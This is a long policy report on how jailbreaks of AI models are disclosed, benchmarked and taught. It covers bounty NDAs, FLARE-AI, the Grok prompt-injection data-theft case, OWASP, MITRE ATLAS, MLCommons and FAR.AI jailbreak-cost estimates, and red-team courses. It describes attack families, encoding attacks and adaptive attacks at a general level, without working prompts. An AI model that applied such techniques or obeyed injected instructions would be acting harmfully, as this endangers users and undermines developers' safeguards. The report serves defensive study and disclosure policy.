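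Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to outside pressure, because the open one followed the government's suspension of Fable 5. The timing supports this explanation. Stricter rules on biology also have a safety argument behind them, since nobody can take back a dangerous answer. But that argument is strongest before the jailbreak is fixed, and Anthropic's NDA still applies afterwards.

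Anthropic accepts other jailbreak reports by email. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), it supports researchers' right to publish after coordinating the timing, leaves them free to report similar flaws elsewhere, and promises not to take legal action over good-faith research. However, the policy excludes adversarial testing of models from its scope and gives a separate address for jailbreak reports, so a finder can't be sure that these promises apply to a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that people outside the bounty programmes have nowhere safe to report a weapons-related jailbreak. Such people can report one to Anthropic, but without a clear assurance against legal action.

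Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they run. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add that Google divides prompt attacks into four categories. Google's vulnerability programme accepts three of them and sends content violations to other channels.

### Google's reason and the reply to it

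Google doesn't think disclosure programmes suit jailbreaks, because it regards fixing jailbreaks as long-term work across several disciplines. It relies on the reporting tools in its products instead. A bounty programme is easiest to run when each report leads to a separate repair, so Google's position is reasonable if a jailbreak can be fixed only by changing how the main model behaves.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples can be enough for a fix. They also tried Google's reporting tools. Users can give an output a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but they get no acknowledgement and can't follow what happens next. They can also report an output as illegal, on a form where Google warns that it may take no action. Neither tool lets users explain the method that produced the output.

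The strongest point in their answer is that the explanation is missing, which matters even if Google is right about how long a fix takes. Engineers who receive a thousand complaints about separate replies still have to work out that one jailbreak produced them all.

SpaceXAI asks people to email it about problems with its models. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the company to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. One case doesn't show how the company treats reports in general. Gleave has contacts at many developers through FAR.AI, but he finds that they still dispute the severity of his findings, set their own timetables and don't guarantee they will act.

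Fear of lawsuits may be one reason for the silence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a developer's record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence. They also note that OpenAI supported a bill to limit liability for mass harm, then backed away from it. This shows that at least one developer worries about liability, but not that the worry caused anyone to ignore a report. Reports could also go unanswered because too few staff handle them, and the person waiting for a reply couldn't tell the difference.

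### Secrecy without an end date

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's strongest objection is that the bounty NDAs never expire. Under coordinated disclosure, the older practice in software security, the embargo lasted a few months and the researcher could still warn other affected parties privately. It is unclear whether the bounty NDAs let a participant tell a second developer about a jailbreak that also works on its model.

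Anthropic follows something close to the older practice when it finds flaws in other people's software. It aims to share the details with defenders 30 days after reporting a critical or high-severity flaw and 45 days after reporting any other, and may do so sooner if a patch is out. Unlike a patched software flaw, a jailbreak that one developer has blocked may still work on another's model. This is a good reason both to let the finder warn other developers and to delay publication until they have had time to respond.

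The developers also grade the reports themselves, often by criteria they don't publish. A low grade saves the developer money and lets it avoid admitting that someone broke a model it advertised as robust. The critics have interests too, because Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks and Gleave's organisation tests models for developers. But anyone can check their complaint about the NDAs against the published terms.

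Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep NDAs for full prompts and harmful outputs, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the jailbreak or a set period has passed. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers about the jailbreak. Each developer would publish its grading criteria and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals. Published statistics would include any cases where the developer's leaders overruled the expert.

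How long an embargo should last depends on how long the fix takes. An embargo of 30 or 45 days would have been enough for Fable 5's new classifier, but retraining a main model could take longer. The embargo has to end even if the developer does nothing, because otherwise a company could keep a finding secret by never answering.

### A clearing house

A finder who wants to warn every affected developer currently has to do it herself. For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house, modelled on CERT/CC, which has brokered software fixes between vendors since 1988. It would do four things:

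1. Take in reports all year from submitters whose identity it has checked.
2. Grade them against one set of criteria, with help from outside specialists.
3. Notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo.
4. Help the finders publish after the embargo, pay them from a fund supplied by the developers, and release statistics such as the time to fix for each model.

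The idea predates their essay. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) presented a paper in which 34 authors called for better protection for researchers and a shared system for reports. Stanford HAI describes the paper's proposed "Disclosure Coordination Center" as a public clearing house for known flaws and developers' efforts to fix them.

A clearing house would let a single report start the disclosure period for every developer. It would also hold working jailbreaks that no one had yet fixed, which criminals and intelligence services would want to steal. If developers funded it, they might influence the grades it gives.

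FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool released on 1 July 2026, does not store reports centrally. The finder answers three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the flaw has already caused harm, and the form then shows only the fields that apply. There can be up to 30 fields, six of them required. The tool suggests recipients based on the models involved and produces a report that other organisations' software can read. The finder can download the report and send it, or let the tool send it.

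Longpre and colleagues designed it after comparing twelve existing reporting systems. The shortest form had seven fields and the longest 53. Three systems allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. These counts cover reports of many kinds of flaw, so they overstate the options for someone reporting a jailbreak. Only the forms of CERT/CC and Google's vulnerability programme asked whether the finder had gone public or was about to, which a developer needs to know to judge how urgent a report is.

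*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of form-filling. FLARE-AI, the reporting system they built, could save much of that time, but at launch it could deliver reports to only a few organisations. According to Carnegie Mellon University, FLARE-AI can send reports to CERT/CC, where experts review them and arrange disclosure with the affected companies if they think disclosure is warranted.

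There is little evidence of the tool's use in practice. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and had security researchers try early versions by filing reports on real flaws they had found. Those sessions helped the designers find confusing terms and missing options. The paper leaves to future research the question of whether the tool leads to more reports or quicker fixes. Developers such as Anthropic and Google gave advice on the design, but that doesn't commit them to fixing anything by a certain date.

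### Sharing between developers

Developers can also share jailbreaks with one another. In March 2025 all member firms of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* includes jailbreaks among its examples.

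Sharing through the Forum could partly make up for the NDAs. An NDA stops the finder from telling a second developer, but Anthropic's bounty terms let the company share submissions for purposes such as safety research. If Anthropic passed a jailbreak on through the Forum, the other members could start on a fix without the finder breaking the NDA.

How often developers share jailbreak reports with each other isn't public. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* described work over the past year to set up the sharing arrangement. In August Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still asking for figures on its use. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, but confidential sharing would leave little public evidence. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) argued in May for clearer protections to encourage companies to share, which suggests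 that some companies still see legal or commercial risks in sharing.

The agreement also leaves out some developers. The Forum's director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They didn't include SpaceXAI or the Chinese developers whose models people can download. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on ChatGPT and also on Grok or DeepSeek therefore can't rely on the Forum to warn every affected developer.

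### Telling a government

A government body can warn companies that would ignore an outsider, and it may be able to test the jailbreak on many models. Anthropic has promised to notify US officials of significant jailbreaks and give them its new safeguards to test. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs to let the person who finds a jailbreak contact officials directly, so that officials don't depend on the developer's account.

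The Fable 5 suspension showed the risk of reporting a jailbreak to officials before anyone agrees on how serious it is. The finder can reduce that risk by sending the developer the same evidence at the same time, including the exact model and settings, so that officials and the developer are at least arguing about the same test.

Governments have also begun to tell companies how to treat people who report flaws. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reports that agencies from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Japan published joint guidance in July on running a disclosure programme. The guidance includes template wording to protect researchers from legal action. It is for companies in general, so it will help people who find jailbreaks only if the developer's programme accepts jailbreak reports.

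### Seventy-eight days with a Grok flaw

Private reporting can fail even where a suitable channel exists. On 3 June 2026 the security firm Adversa told xAI and its bounty programme about a flaw in the Grok chatbot that let an attacker steal users' chats and other personal data. The flaw was a prompt injection rather than a jailbreak. According to Cyber Security News, xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix and didn't reply to messages on 4 and 10 August. The flaw still worked on 20 August, 78 days after the report, when Ars Technica published *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026).

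Under Anthropic's 30-day target for serious software flaws, Adversa could have published in early July. Waiting until August gave xAI more time but left users uninformed for longer, and there was still no fix by then. Prompt injections are hard to prevent, so the lack of a complete fix doesn't prove that xAI was idle, though it could still have answered the messages.

Some researchers go public because they think a company has dismissed their reports. In *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, Willison quotes a researcher who had spent weeks answering xAI's questions about earlier data-theft flaws. The company closed every report as "Informational", and he decided he had to publish to warn people.

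Publishing a problem sometimes gets a quick response. In July 2026 a researcher reported that the coding tool Grok Build was uploading far more of its customers' code than it needed. The uploads appeared to stop shortly after the findings were published, and SpaceXAI, the company behind the tool, promised to delete the data, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). Users didn't have to install anything, so the company had probably changed something on its own servers. This is good evidence that publicity can get a company to make an easy change, but it is less informative about jailbreaks, which a company may want to fix without yet knowing how.

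### Publish or wait

Besides adding pressure, publication helps companies that rent a model and run their own guard. They can train that guard on a published jailbreak, but they usually hear nothing about a private report. Publication also shows buyers how well a developer's safeguards work. If a criminal group has already found the same jailbreak, secrecy mainly keeps defenders from knowing about it.

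The argument for delay is that publishing a jailbreak gives it to people who could never have found it themselves. Publication also does not guarantee a fix, since some jailbreaks posted in 2023 kept working for months.

Publishing a jailbreak in full typically exposes a model to many attackers, but only for a short time if the developer responds quickly. A private report that goes unanswered leaves the model exposed to fewer attackers, possibly for much longer. Which is worse depends on the harm. If one answer could help someone build a biological weapon, even a few days of wide exposure may be unacceptable. If the harm builds up over thousands of small frauds, a long exposure to fewer attackers could do more damage.

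Publishing an outline of a jailbreak without the prompts, as GAO's report did, is often a reasonable compromise. But an outline helps attackers most when the model is well defended, because the name of the attack family may be the information they lacked. If the model is weakly defended, attackers can easily find a jailbreak using public techniques, so a hint saves them little effort. A finder should therefore reveal less about a jailbreak of a well-defended model until the fix is in place.

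Severity ratings can give people who find jailbreaks another reason to publish them. Confidential jailbreaks score lower than public ones on Anthropic's draft severity scale, so if a developer handles reports in order of score, someone who reports privately may wait longer for a fix than someone who posts on X. A fixed publication date would reduce that incentive, because the developer would know when the jailbreak would become public and its score would rise.

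Delaying disclosure also achieves less for open-weight models. Dataconomy (2025) reported that in August 2025 Pliny the Liberator publicly announced a jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models around the time of their release, although OpenAI was running a $500,000 red-teaming challenge. A private report might have helped OpenAI with later models, but it could not have protected the copies that people had already downloaded.

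In July 2026, Pliny reportedly said that he was withholding a universal jailbreak. The claim should be treated as unconfirmed because outsiders can't tell whether a withheld jailbreak exists, whether it works or how widely it applies. It also wouldn't be reflected in a developer's public statements, such as Anthropic's on 30 June that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

Someone who finds a jailbreak can let others check the claim without publishing the method. A trusted tester such as AISI could try the jailbreak and confirm the result. The finder could also post a cryptographic hash of the prompt, a short code computed from its text that doesn't reveal the text. If the finder later published the prompt, anyone could recompute the hash and verify that the finder had the prompt when the hash was posted. The hash wouldn't show that the prompt had worked, and it wouldn't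 help the developer fix anything in the meantime.

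## Keeping security tests and standards current

A developer can block a new jailbreak within weeks, but the documents that buyers and auditors use to judge its model may take more than a year to cover that jailbreak. Four of these documents differ widely in how often they change and how detailed they are.

OWASP, the software security non-profit, ranks the ten most serious risks to applications built on language models, and published its newest ranking in August (OWASP, 2026). MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, keeps ATLAS, a catalogue of the ways attackers target AI systems. The current edition of AI 100-2, NIST's taxonomy of attacks and mitigations, is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark is the only one of these four resources that involves attacking real models and grading them.

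| Document | Editions | Latest as of December 2026 | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | 2023; 17 November 2024 (the "2025" edition); 3 August 2026 | 2026 edition | Ten broad classes of risk |
| MITRE ATLAS | 18 updates from June 2021 to October 2025; monthly since spring 2026 | Version 2026.07 | Individual techniques, but a single entry for jailbreaks |
| NIST AI 100-2 | 4 January 2024; 24 March 2025 | March 2025 edition | Broad classes of attack |
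| MLCommons jailbreak benchmark | v0.5 (draft), 2025; v0.7 (method only), 16 February 2026 | v0.5 for results, v0.7 for method | Specific attacks, kept secret, from several families |

Most of these dates come from the publishers themselves. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* gives the year of OWASP's first edition, TrustThink's *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025* (2025) gives the day of its second, and Digital Policy Alert's *Published updated NIST Guidance on Adversarial Machine Learning Threats (NIST.AI.100-2 E2025)* gives the exact days for NIST.

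An attack family that appeared in December 2024, just after OWASP published its second edition, could not have been added until the third edition 20 months later. NIST published its two editions nearly 15 months apart and has not published another in the more than 20 months since. In June 2025 it noted an error in the current edition and left the correction to a future update.

ATLAS changes faster. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 18 updates in a little over four years, about one every three months and never more than seven months apart. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has since moved to monthly releases and produced its first rapid response report on a new incident. With monthly releases, a test report that cites "ATLAS" without a version number soon becomes hard to interpret.

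MLCommons planned to release the full version 1.0 of its benchmark in the first quarter of 2026. In February it instead published v0.7, which sets out a method and which MLCommons says "is not a Benchmark release". In mid-2026 MLCommons still listed v0.5 as a draft. The v0.5 results do not name the models, so a buyer can't use them to look up a particular product.

### Classes and techniques

A security document can stay accurate for years if its categories are broad enough. The 2026 edition of OWASP's list kept all ten categories, reordered eight and renamed one, according to Real Python. Prompt injection was still in first place, even though thousands of people had invented new jailbreaks since the previous edition.

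Broad categories can change too. According to *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, only three categories stayed unchanged between the 2023 and 2025 editions. The field was new in 2023, and the categories may have settled since, but one stable revision is not much evidence of that.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has a single entry for jailbreaks, created in October 2023, which mentions particular methods mainly through its 14 references. MITRE therefore does not need to change the entry when a new jailbreak appears. It last modified the entry on 27 May 2026, but it modified most of the other techniques on the same day, so this may have been a bulk edit rather than a review of jailbreaks.

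The more specific parts of ATLAS have changed much more. According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, the number of techniques rose from 66 in the autumn of 2025 to 84 that November, as MITRE added attacks on agents. MITRE also had to rename an entry called "LLM Plugin Compromise" because models now use tools in other ways.

A full list of techniques would be out of date as soon as someone published it. NIST reported in a presentation that a search of one preprint server had found more than 11,354 papers on attacking and defending machine learning between 2021 and July 2024, or roughly 270 a month. Only some of these papers concern jailbreaks, since most machine learning does not involve language models, but no committee could review even a tenth of each month's papers.

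A document that ages slowly leaves the tester to choose nearly everything that makes a test demanding, including the wordings, the harmful requests, the number of attempts, the model's settings and the attack success rate that counts as a failure. Two auditors can both report that they tested for prompt injection even if one tried a single prompt from 2023 and the other tried forty rewordings of each of this month's attack families.

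Suppliers that claim to have tested for prompt injection may not have tested for the same problem. None of OWASP's ten categories is called jailbreaking, and the nearest is prompt injection. MLCommons quotes a forthcoming update to an international standard, ISO/IEC 22989, that treats jailbreaking as prompt injection by the user. A supplier's tests could therefore cover jailbreaks, hidden instructions in documents, or both, and a buyer should ask which.

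Evidence from real incidents helps set priorities, but it is less useful for new attacks. For the 2026 edition, OWASP compared its experts' ranking with thousands of incidents. Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity, which supports the project, says the two matched most clearly on excessive agency, the risk of giving a model too much power to act. But an incident is recorded only after someone notices it, so a month-old attack family will hardly appear in the data.

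ATLAS also grades techniques by the evidence for them. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. ATLAS grades jailbreaking as "realized", which is a good reason to test for jailbreaks, but the grade doesn't help testers choose which ones to test.

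### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates safety

Suppose a test suite contains 200 published jailbreaks from ten attack families, and a model blocks them all. If two new families then appear and the model fails against both, it still scores 100% because the suite contains neither.

The score may have been too high from the start. Once a suite is public, a developer can train a classifier on the 200 prompts, either deliberately or because they circulate in the data it collects. The classifier may then recognise those prompts without recognising the trick behind them. FAR.AI rewrote published jailbreaks for its own tests instead of copying them because, according to *AI Security Leaderboard*, developers patch the exact prompts that circulate widely while the underlying mechanism often still works.

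Published attacks are also an unbalanced sample. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind v0.7, warns that well-publicised styles dominate test collections. Less visible families, such as attacks that encode a request, may be underrepresented. A model can then do well because its developer prepared for the famous attacks.

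Attackers can adjust to whatever defence they face. In October 2025, researchers reported attacks on 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, with each attack adapted to the defence it targeted. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero.

The researchers put considerable resources into each attack, so 90% is closer to what a determined expert can achieve than to what an ordinary user would. The near-zero figures weren't necessarily wrong, but they came from tests that used fixed lists of attacks, or automated attacks that had little computing power and weren't designed for the defence being tested. It is a mistake to read them as the success rate of an attacker who knows the defence and keeps trying.

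A fixed set of jailbreaks is still useful for finding poorly defended models. If a model fails against a jailbreak that has been public for two years, its developer has missed something easy. A pass is much less informative, because the model may have a sound defence or may only have memorised the list.

Secret attacks solve part of the problem. MLCommons discloses the attack families in its v0.5 benchmark but not the attacks. It gave 39 text models 1,200 harmful requests, first plainly and then with attacks, and calculated a "resilience gap":

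resilience gap = safe replies without attacks (%) − safe replies with attacks (%)

The average gap was 19.81 percentage points. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports that 35 of the 39 models got a lower grade under attack, 29 by one grade and six by two.

However, MLCommons explains that the harmful requests themselves come from a public dataset. A developer could have trained on them and raised its model's score in the plain test. The program that judged the replies also made many mistakes. Its false safe rate was 17.1% and its false unsafe rate was 29.7%, which MLCommons says are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions. The results are decent evidence that attacks make most models less safe, but they are too rough to rank two models with similar scores.

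### Maintaining a test suite

A team that wants more than a public benchmark offers needs its own test suite. The oldest jailbreaks should stay in it as regression tests, which check that a change hasn't reopened a hole that was already fixed. They catch failures like the public jailbreak that worked unchanged on the new DeepSeek model. Old tests also take little effort because they are already written.

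The test suite should include at least one example of each new attack family. Adding every posted jailbreak would fill the suite with rewordings and let the most popular family dominate the score. But a single prompt can also mislead testers, because a model may block that wording and fail to block another. Maple and colleagues recommend including several variants of a mechanism when it takes different forms, and they place each attack in exactly one category so that two testers count it the same way. They also limit the main benchmark score to a first tier of mechanisms and keep further tiers for research. A security team could similarly run a small core set of tests on every release and a larger collection occasionally.

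Testers should keep some attacks from the people who train the defence. If the model does well on known attacks but badly on held-back attacks from the same families, the defence has probably learned the specific prompts rather than the weakness they exploit. The drawback is that outsiders can't reproduce a result without the prompts. Testing a rented model also exposes the held-back prompts to its provider, which may store and study them, so testers should replace some of them regularly.

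The team should rerun the suite after every change to the model or the classifier. Providers don't always announce changes, so scheduled runs, perhaps monthly, also make sense. The team should record each result with its date, the settings, and the versions of the model, the classifier, the test suite and the program that judged the replies. If that program changes, the team should rejudge the stored replies with the new version. Otherwise, a stricter judge will make the model look weaker. Every run should also include harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would pass all the attack tests.

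An invented example shows why the results should stay separate:

| Date | Model and classifier | Old attacks blocked | New families blocked | Held-back attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Model A, classifier 1 | 196 of 200 | None added yet | 14 of 20 |
| 10 April | Model A, classifier 2 | 200 of 200 | 1 of 2 | 14 of 20 |
| 2 June | Model B, classifier 2 | 188 of 200 | 2 of 2 | 15 of 20 |

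In April the new classifier closed the last four known holes but did no better on attacks its makers hadn't seen. In June the new model handled both new attack families but reopened 12 old holes. A single overall score would have gone from 95% to 97% to 92% without showing what to repair.

The rise from 14 to 15 held-back attacks blocked is too small to show improvement, since one lucky refusal could account for it. Even blocking all 20 would be consistent with attacks of that kind succeeding up to 14% of the time, at the 95% confidence level. A model's replies to the same prompt can also vary, so a team should try each attack several times before counting it as blocked.

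Comparisons over time are most likely to go wrong when the test suite changes. If a team adds ten hard attacks, the score falls although the model is the same. Maple and colleagues point out that without a shared structure, nobody can tell an improvement in the model from a change in the attacks. Teams can solve this by running the old version of the suite alongside the new one for at least one release.

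FAR.AI could compare two versions of Grok because it ran the same attacks on both. Its experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. *AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the newer model did about as badly or worse in the other four areas of misuse. A buyer who saw only the biology result would have thought the model was becoming safer.

### The cost of a reliable jailbreak

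FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, estimates how hard an attacker would have to work, measured as the cost of finding one universal jailbreak. Buyers can't get this from the percentage of attacks a model blocks. The cost was under $300 for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that finding one, if one exists, would cost more than $14,000.

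The method starts from 67 building blocks, of which 23 carry the harmful request, 21 make an attack more persuasive, 17 transform the text or convert it to another medium, and 6 are fixed follow-up messages. They can form more than 100 million valid combinations, far too many to test, so FAR.AI drew 1,000 at random and had experts assemble another 500.

In simplified form, the estimate is

cost ≈ c / p

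where *c* is the cost of testing one combination and *p* is the share of combinations that turn out to be universal. The 63 universal jailbreaks from the random search on Grok make *p* 6.3%, so at $58 per jailbreak each test cost about $3.65. The 18 on Gemini give 1.8% and about $5 per test. FAR.AI's full calculation also corrects for jailbreaks that largely duplicate one another.

When a search finds nothing, the success rate *p* can't be set to zero, because the cost would then be infinite. Statisticians instead use the largest *p* that would not make 1,000 failures in a row surprising. At 95% confidence, that is about 0.3%, or one success in about 330 attempts, which would cost about $1,700 at $5 each. The published bound is about eight times higher, so it must reflect more expensive tests on these two models, a less cautious confidence level or other corrections. The hundredfold gap between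 the models is therefore not due only to how often attacks worked. *AI Security Leaderboard* says that other ways of calculating the cost change the amounts but not the order of the models.

These costs are for someone who already has FAR.AI's toolkit and searches blindly. Skill helps a great deal. Of the 500 combinations experts assembled, 385 (77%) were universal on Grok and 231 (46%) on Gemini. If each test cost the same as before, a universal jailbreak would cost about $5 on Grok and $11 on Gemini, not counting the experts' time.

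Publication can lower the cost in the same way. An attacker who reads which building blocks work together no longer has to search at random, and so gains much of the expert's advantage. If someone posts a complete, working jailbreak, finding it costs almost nothing until the developer blocks it. A new technique could also lower the cost of finding a jailbreak for the two strongest models, because the $14,000 estimate covers only combinations of the blocks FAR.AI had in July. The leaderboard figure therefore needs a date, as a severity rating does.

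FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the leaderboard. To meet version 1.0, a model must reliably withstand known or easily discovered jailbreaks built from the listed techniques when the request concerns cyberattacks or weapons of mass casualty. A model that meets the standard may still be insecure. FAR.AI argues that any frontier developer can meet it with defences that competitors already use and have described publicly, so a model that fails lacks protection its developer could have given it.

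This is a sensible use of a fixed set, since it relies on failures rather than passes. FAR.AI has also kept some of its attacks secret, which makes the test harder to train for. But version 1.0 leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, though a determined attacker can be expected to use them. FAR.AI has put these off to later versions because they are often more complex and expensive. A purchasing contract that requires the standard should therefore name the version and specify who will retest the model when the next version appears.

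## Training security staff in a field that keeps changing

Staff knowledge goes out of date, as tests do, and retraining ten people takes longer than retraining a classifier. An analyst who understands why past jailbreaks worked has a better chance of recognising a new one than an analyst who has only memorised them. Training time is limited, so it makes sense to spend most of it on knowledge that will still be useful in several years and to cover the rest in short, frequent updates.

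Security staff need to learn about more than jailbreaks. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2026) describes risks at every stage of a system's life, from collecting training data to monitoring the finished product. In one of its examples, Samsung engineers leaked proprietary source code by pasting it into ChatGPT for help with debugging. No attacker was involved, so training staff to spot jailbreaks would not have prevented the leak.

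### What lasts and what expires

The time spans below are rough judgements, and several of the lasting subjects have parts that expire.

| Knowledge | Useful for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Why models can be talked round | Years | Models learn from examples where to refuse, and no training method so far has made that boundary exact |
| Attack families | Years, with additions | Rewording a jailbreak doesn't change the weakness it relies on |
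| Threat modelling | Years | It starts from what a system can do and whom a failure would hurt, not from any one attack |
| Experimental method | Indefinitely | Controls and repeated trials work the same way on every model |
| Reporting | Years, except for forms and addresses | A developer always needs the method, model version and settings to reproduce a finding |
| Law and authorisation | Years, except for programme terms | Permission separates a test from an attack, but legislators and developers revise the details |
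| Particular wordings | Weeks or months, sometimes longer | Developers block the wordings that circulate, and attackers change them |
| Which model falls to which attack | Until the model or its safeguards change | A developer can change either without notice |
| Tool commands | Until the tool's next major release | Maintainers rename options and replace components |

Some of the best evidence about what lasts as the field changes comes from Microsoft's AI red team, which by October 2024 had tested more than 100 products in over 80 operations. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes every attack by the same five elements: the system, the actor, the methods, the weakness and the impact. The actor may be a criminal or an ordinary user who triggers a failure by accident. The team chooses the impact first, then works backwards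 to the ways someone could cause it. This keeps staff from spending time on attacks that would do little harm if they succeeded.

The Microsoft team's experience also suggests teaching staff rules that stay true as models change. For example, an encoded request can only work if the model understands the encoding, so testers can skip such attacks on a model too small to decode them. An analyst who knows this rule can apply it to models released after her training, whereas a list of the models that are vulnerable to encoded requests goes out of date with every release.

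Simple methods often worked as well as mathematically sophisticated ones. In one published case, a video-processing application used an outdated component with a well-known type of flaw that could have let an attacker reach internal systems. This flaw had nothing to do with how language models behave, so conventional security training is still valuable.

These lessons come from one company's experience, with no comparison group, and Microsoft chose which cases to publish. But they are mostly about method, so they should stay relevant longer than the attacks that illustrate them.

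Trainees need real examples as well as principles to recognise an attack family in a log. Those examples will go out of date, so a team can label each one with its date, the model version and the day someone last checked that it worked. Teaching two or three very different examples of each family also makes trainees less likely to confuse an attack's wording with the weakness it exploits.

### Five courses

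Commercial providers now sell several courses on attacking AI systems. OffSec's *Cybersecurity Training in the Age of AI* (2026) promotes AI-300, which covers attacks on a company's AI systems, from reconnaissance to what an intruder does after getting in. Students practise on language models, document-retrieval systems and groups of agents. OffSec argues that recorded material can't keep up with AI and that students need live instructors who can answer their questions. The argument is plausible, but OffSec sells live instruction and gives no figures comparing it with recorded material.

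SANS's *SEC536* covers similar topics in three days, or in 18 hours of self-paced study over four months. Its 15 labs cover subjects including jailbreaks, prompt injection, stolen models and attacks on agents. SANS says the course links each attack to a control or design decision that would have stopped it. Students take home a virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs on their own computer) with the 15 labs, five shorter exercises and a set-up exercise. The course prepares them for the GIAC AI Penetration Tester certificate.

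Learn Prompting's *AI Red Teaming and AI Security Masterclass + AIRTP+ Certification* requires only familiarity with tools like ChatGPT, whereas SANS expects students to know web and application security. The course takes about 25 hours, with nearly 12 spent on video and about 13 on reading and three practical projects. Its techniques come from the first HackAPrompt contest, whose organisers published their results in 2023. The guest lecturers include Valen Tagliabue, the jailbreaker who tested Claude, and Richard Lundeen of Microsoft's red team. Most of the student reviews that Learn Prompting displays describe earlier live classes, but buyers now get recordings.

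Graduate School USA's *AI Red Teaming and Assurance Course* is for government staff and lasts two days. It uses written scenarios instead of a lab so that people who buy or oversee AI systems can take it alongside testers. Participants learn to scope a test, write rules of engagement and decide when a finding has become an incident. They also build an assurance case, a documented argument that a system is trustworthy enough for its purpose, which an oversight body can audit claim by claim.

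*A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (Feng and Baker-Robinson, 2025) describes the fifth course, a four-part course at Portland State University. Students try out different models, build applications on them, attack those applications and then use models for security work. In one exercise they start with a carelessly built agent that lets a user delete a database, then work with a safer version that accepts only one kind of query and checks the input. Comparing the two designs teaches them more about defence than a successful attack alone would. The university has published the slides, labs, code and recordings for anyone to use or modify.

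| Course | Hands-on work | Assessment | Stated revision or renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-300 (OffSec) | Labs modelled on company systems | 24-hour supervised practical exam | None stated |
| SEC536 (SANS) | 15 labs in 18 hours | Prepares for a separate certificate | None stated |
| AIRTP+ (Learn Prompting) | Three projects | 24-hour open-note exam with 40 questions and two live challenges | Certificate valid for two years; future course updates included |
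| AI Red Teaming and Assurance (Graduate School USA) | Scenarios, no lab | Final scenario; no exam stated | None stated; three sessions scheduled for 2027 |
| Portland State course | Lab exercises throughout | No exam described | None stated; taught twice in 2024 |

Only AIRTP+ has a stated expiry date, and two years is a long time in this field. Someone who passes in December 2026 will be certified until December 2028. By then, MITRE will have released two dozen more versions of ATLAS if it keeps to its monthly schedule. Learn Prompting promises course updates but gives no dates for them, and people who have already passed the exam don't have to study them. Employers should ask when a candidate took the exam and what they have practised since.

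Continuing-education credits show that someone spent time on the subject, but they don't show how recent the material was either. SANS awards 18 credits and Learn Prompting 11, mostly in line with the hours of teaching, and people use such credits to renew other certificates.

A red teamer with a security background would get most from the OffSec or SANS courses, a developer could start with the free Portland State labs, and a manager who has to accept or reject a system's risks may need the assurance course more than any lab. Whichever course they take, staff will still have to learn about their own system and the attacks that have reached it.

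### The NICE framework

Employers in the United States can also consult the NICE framework, NIST's catalogue of the tasks, knowledge and skills in cybersecurity work. NIST added an AI Security area in March 2024, but at first it had only a title, an identifier and a description.

NIST took 21 months to fill it in. In September 2024, NIST planned to release a draft around the turn of the year (NIST, 2024), but it did not open comments until 2 June 2025 (NIST, *Proposed NICE Framework Updates for Public Comment*, 2025). It published the final list on 3 December. The list has 70 knowledge statements, 31 of them new, and 20 skill statements, seven of them new (NIST, *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0*, 2025).

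The description also changed. The earlier version, reproduced by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, was about securing AI against cyberattacks, containing it and countering malicious users. The December version is about understanding AI systems and using them securely, to get the benefits while limiting the risks. It suits a wider range of staff, but someone could fit it without ever having tested a model's safeguards.

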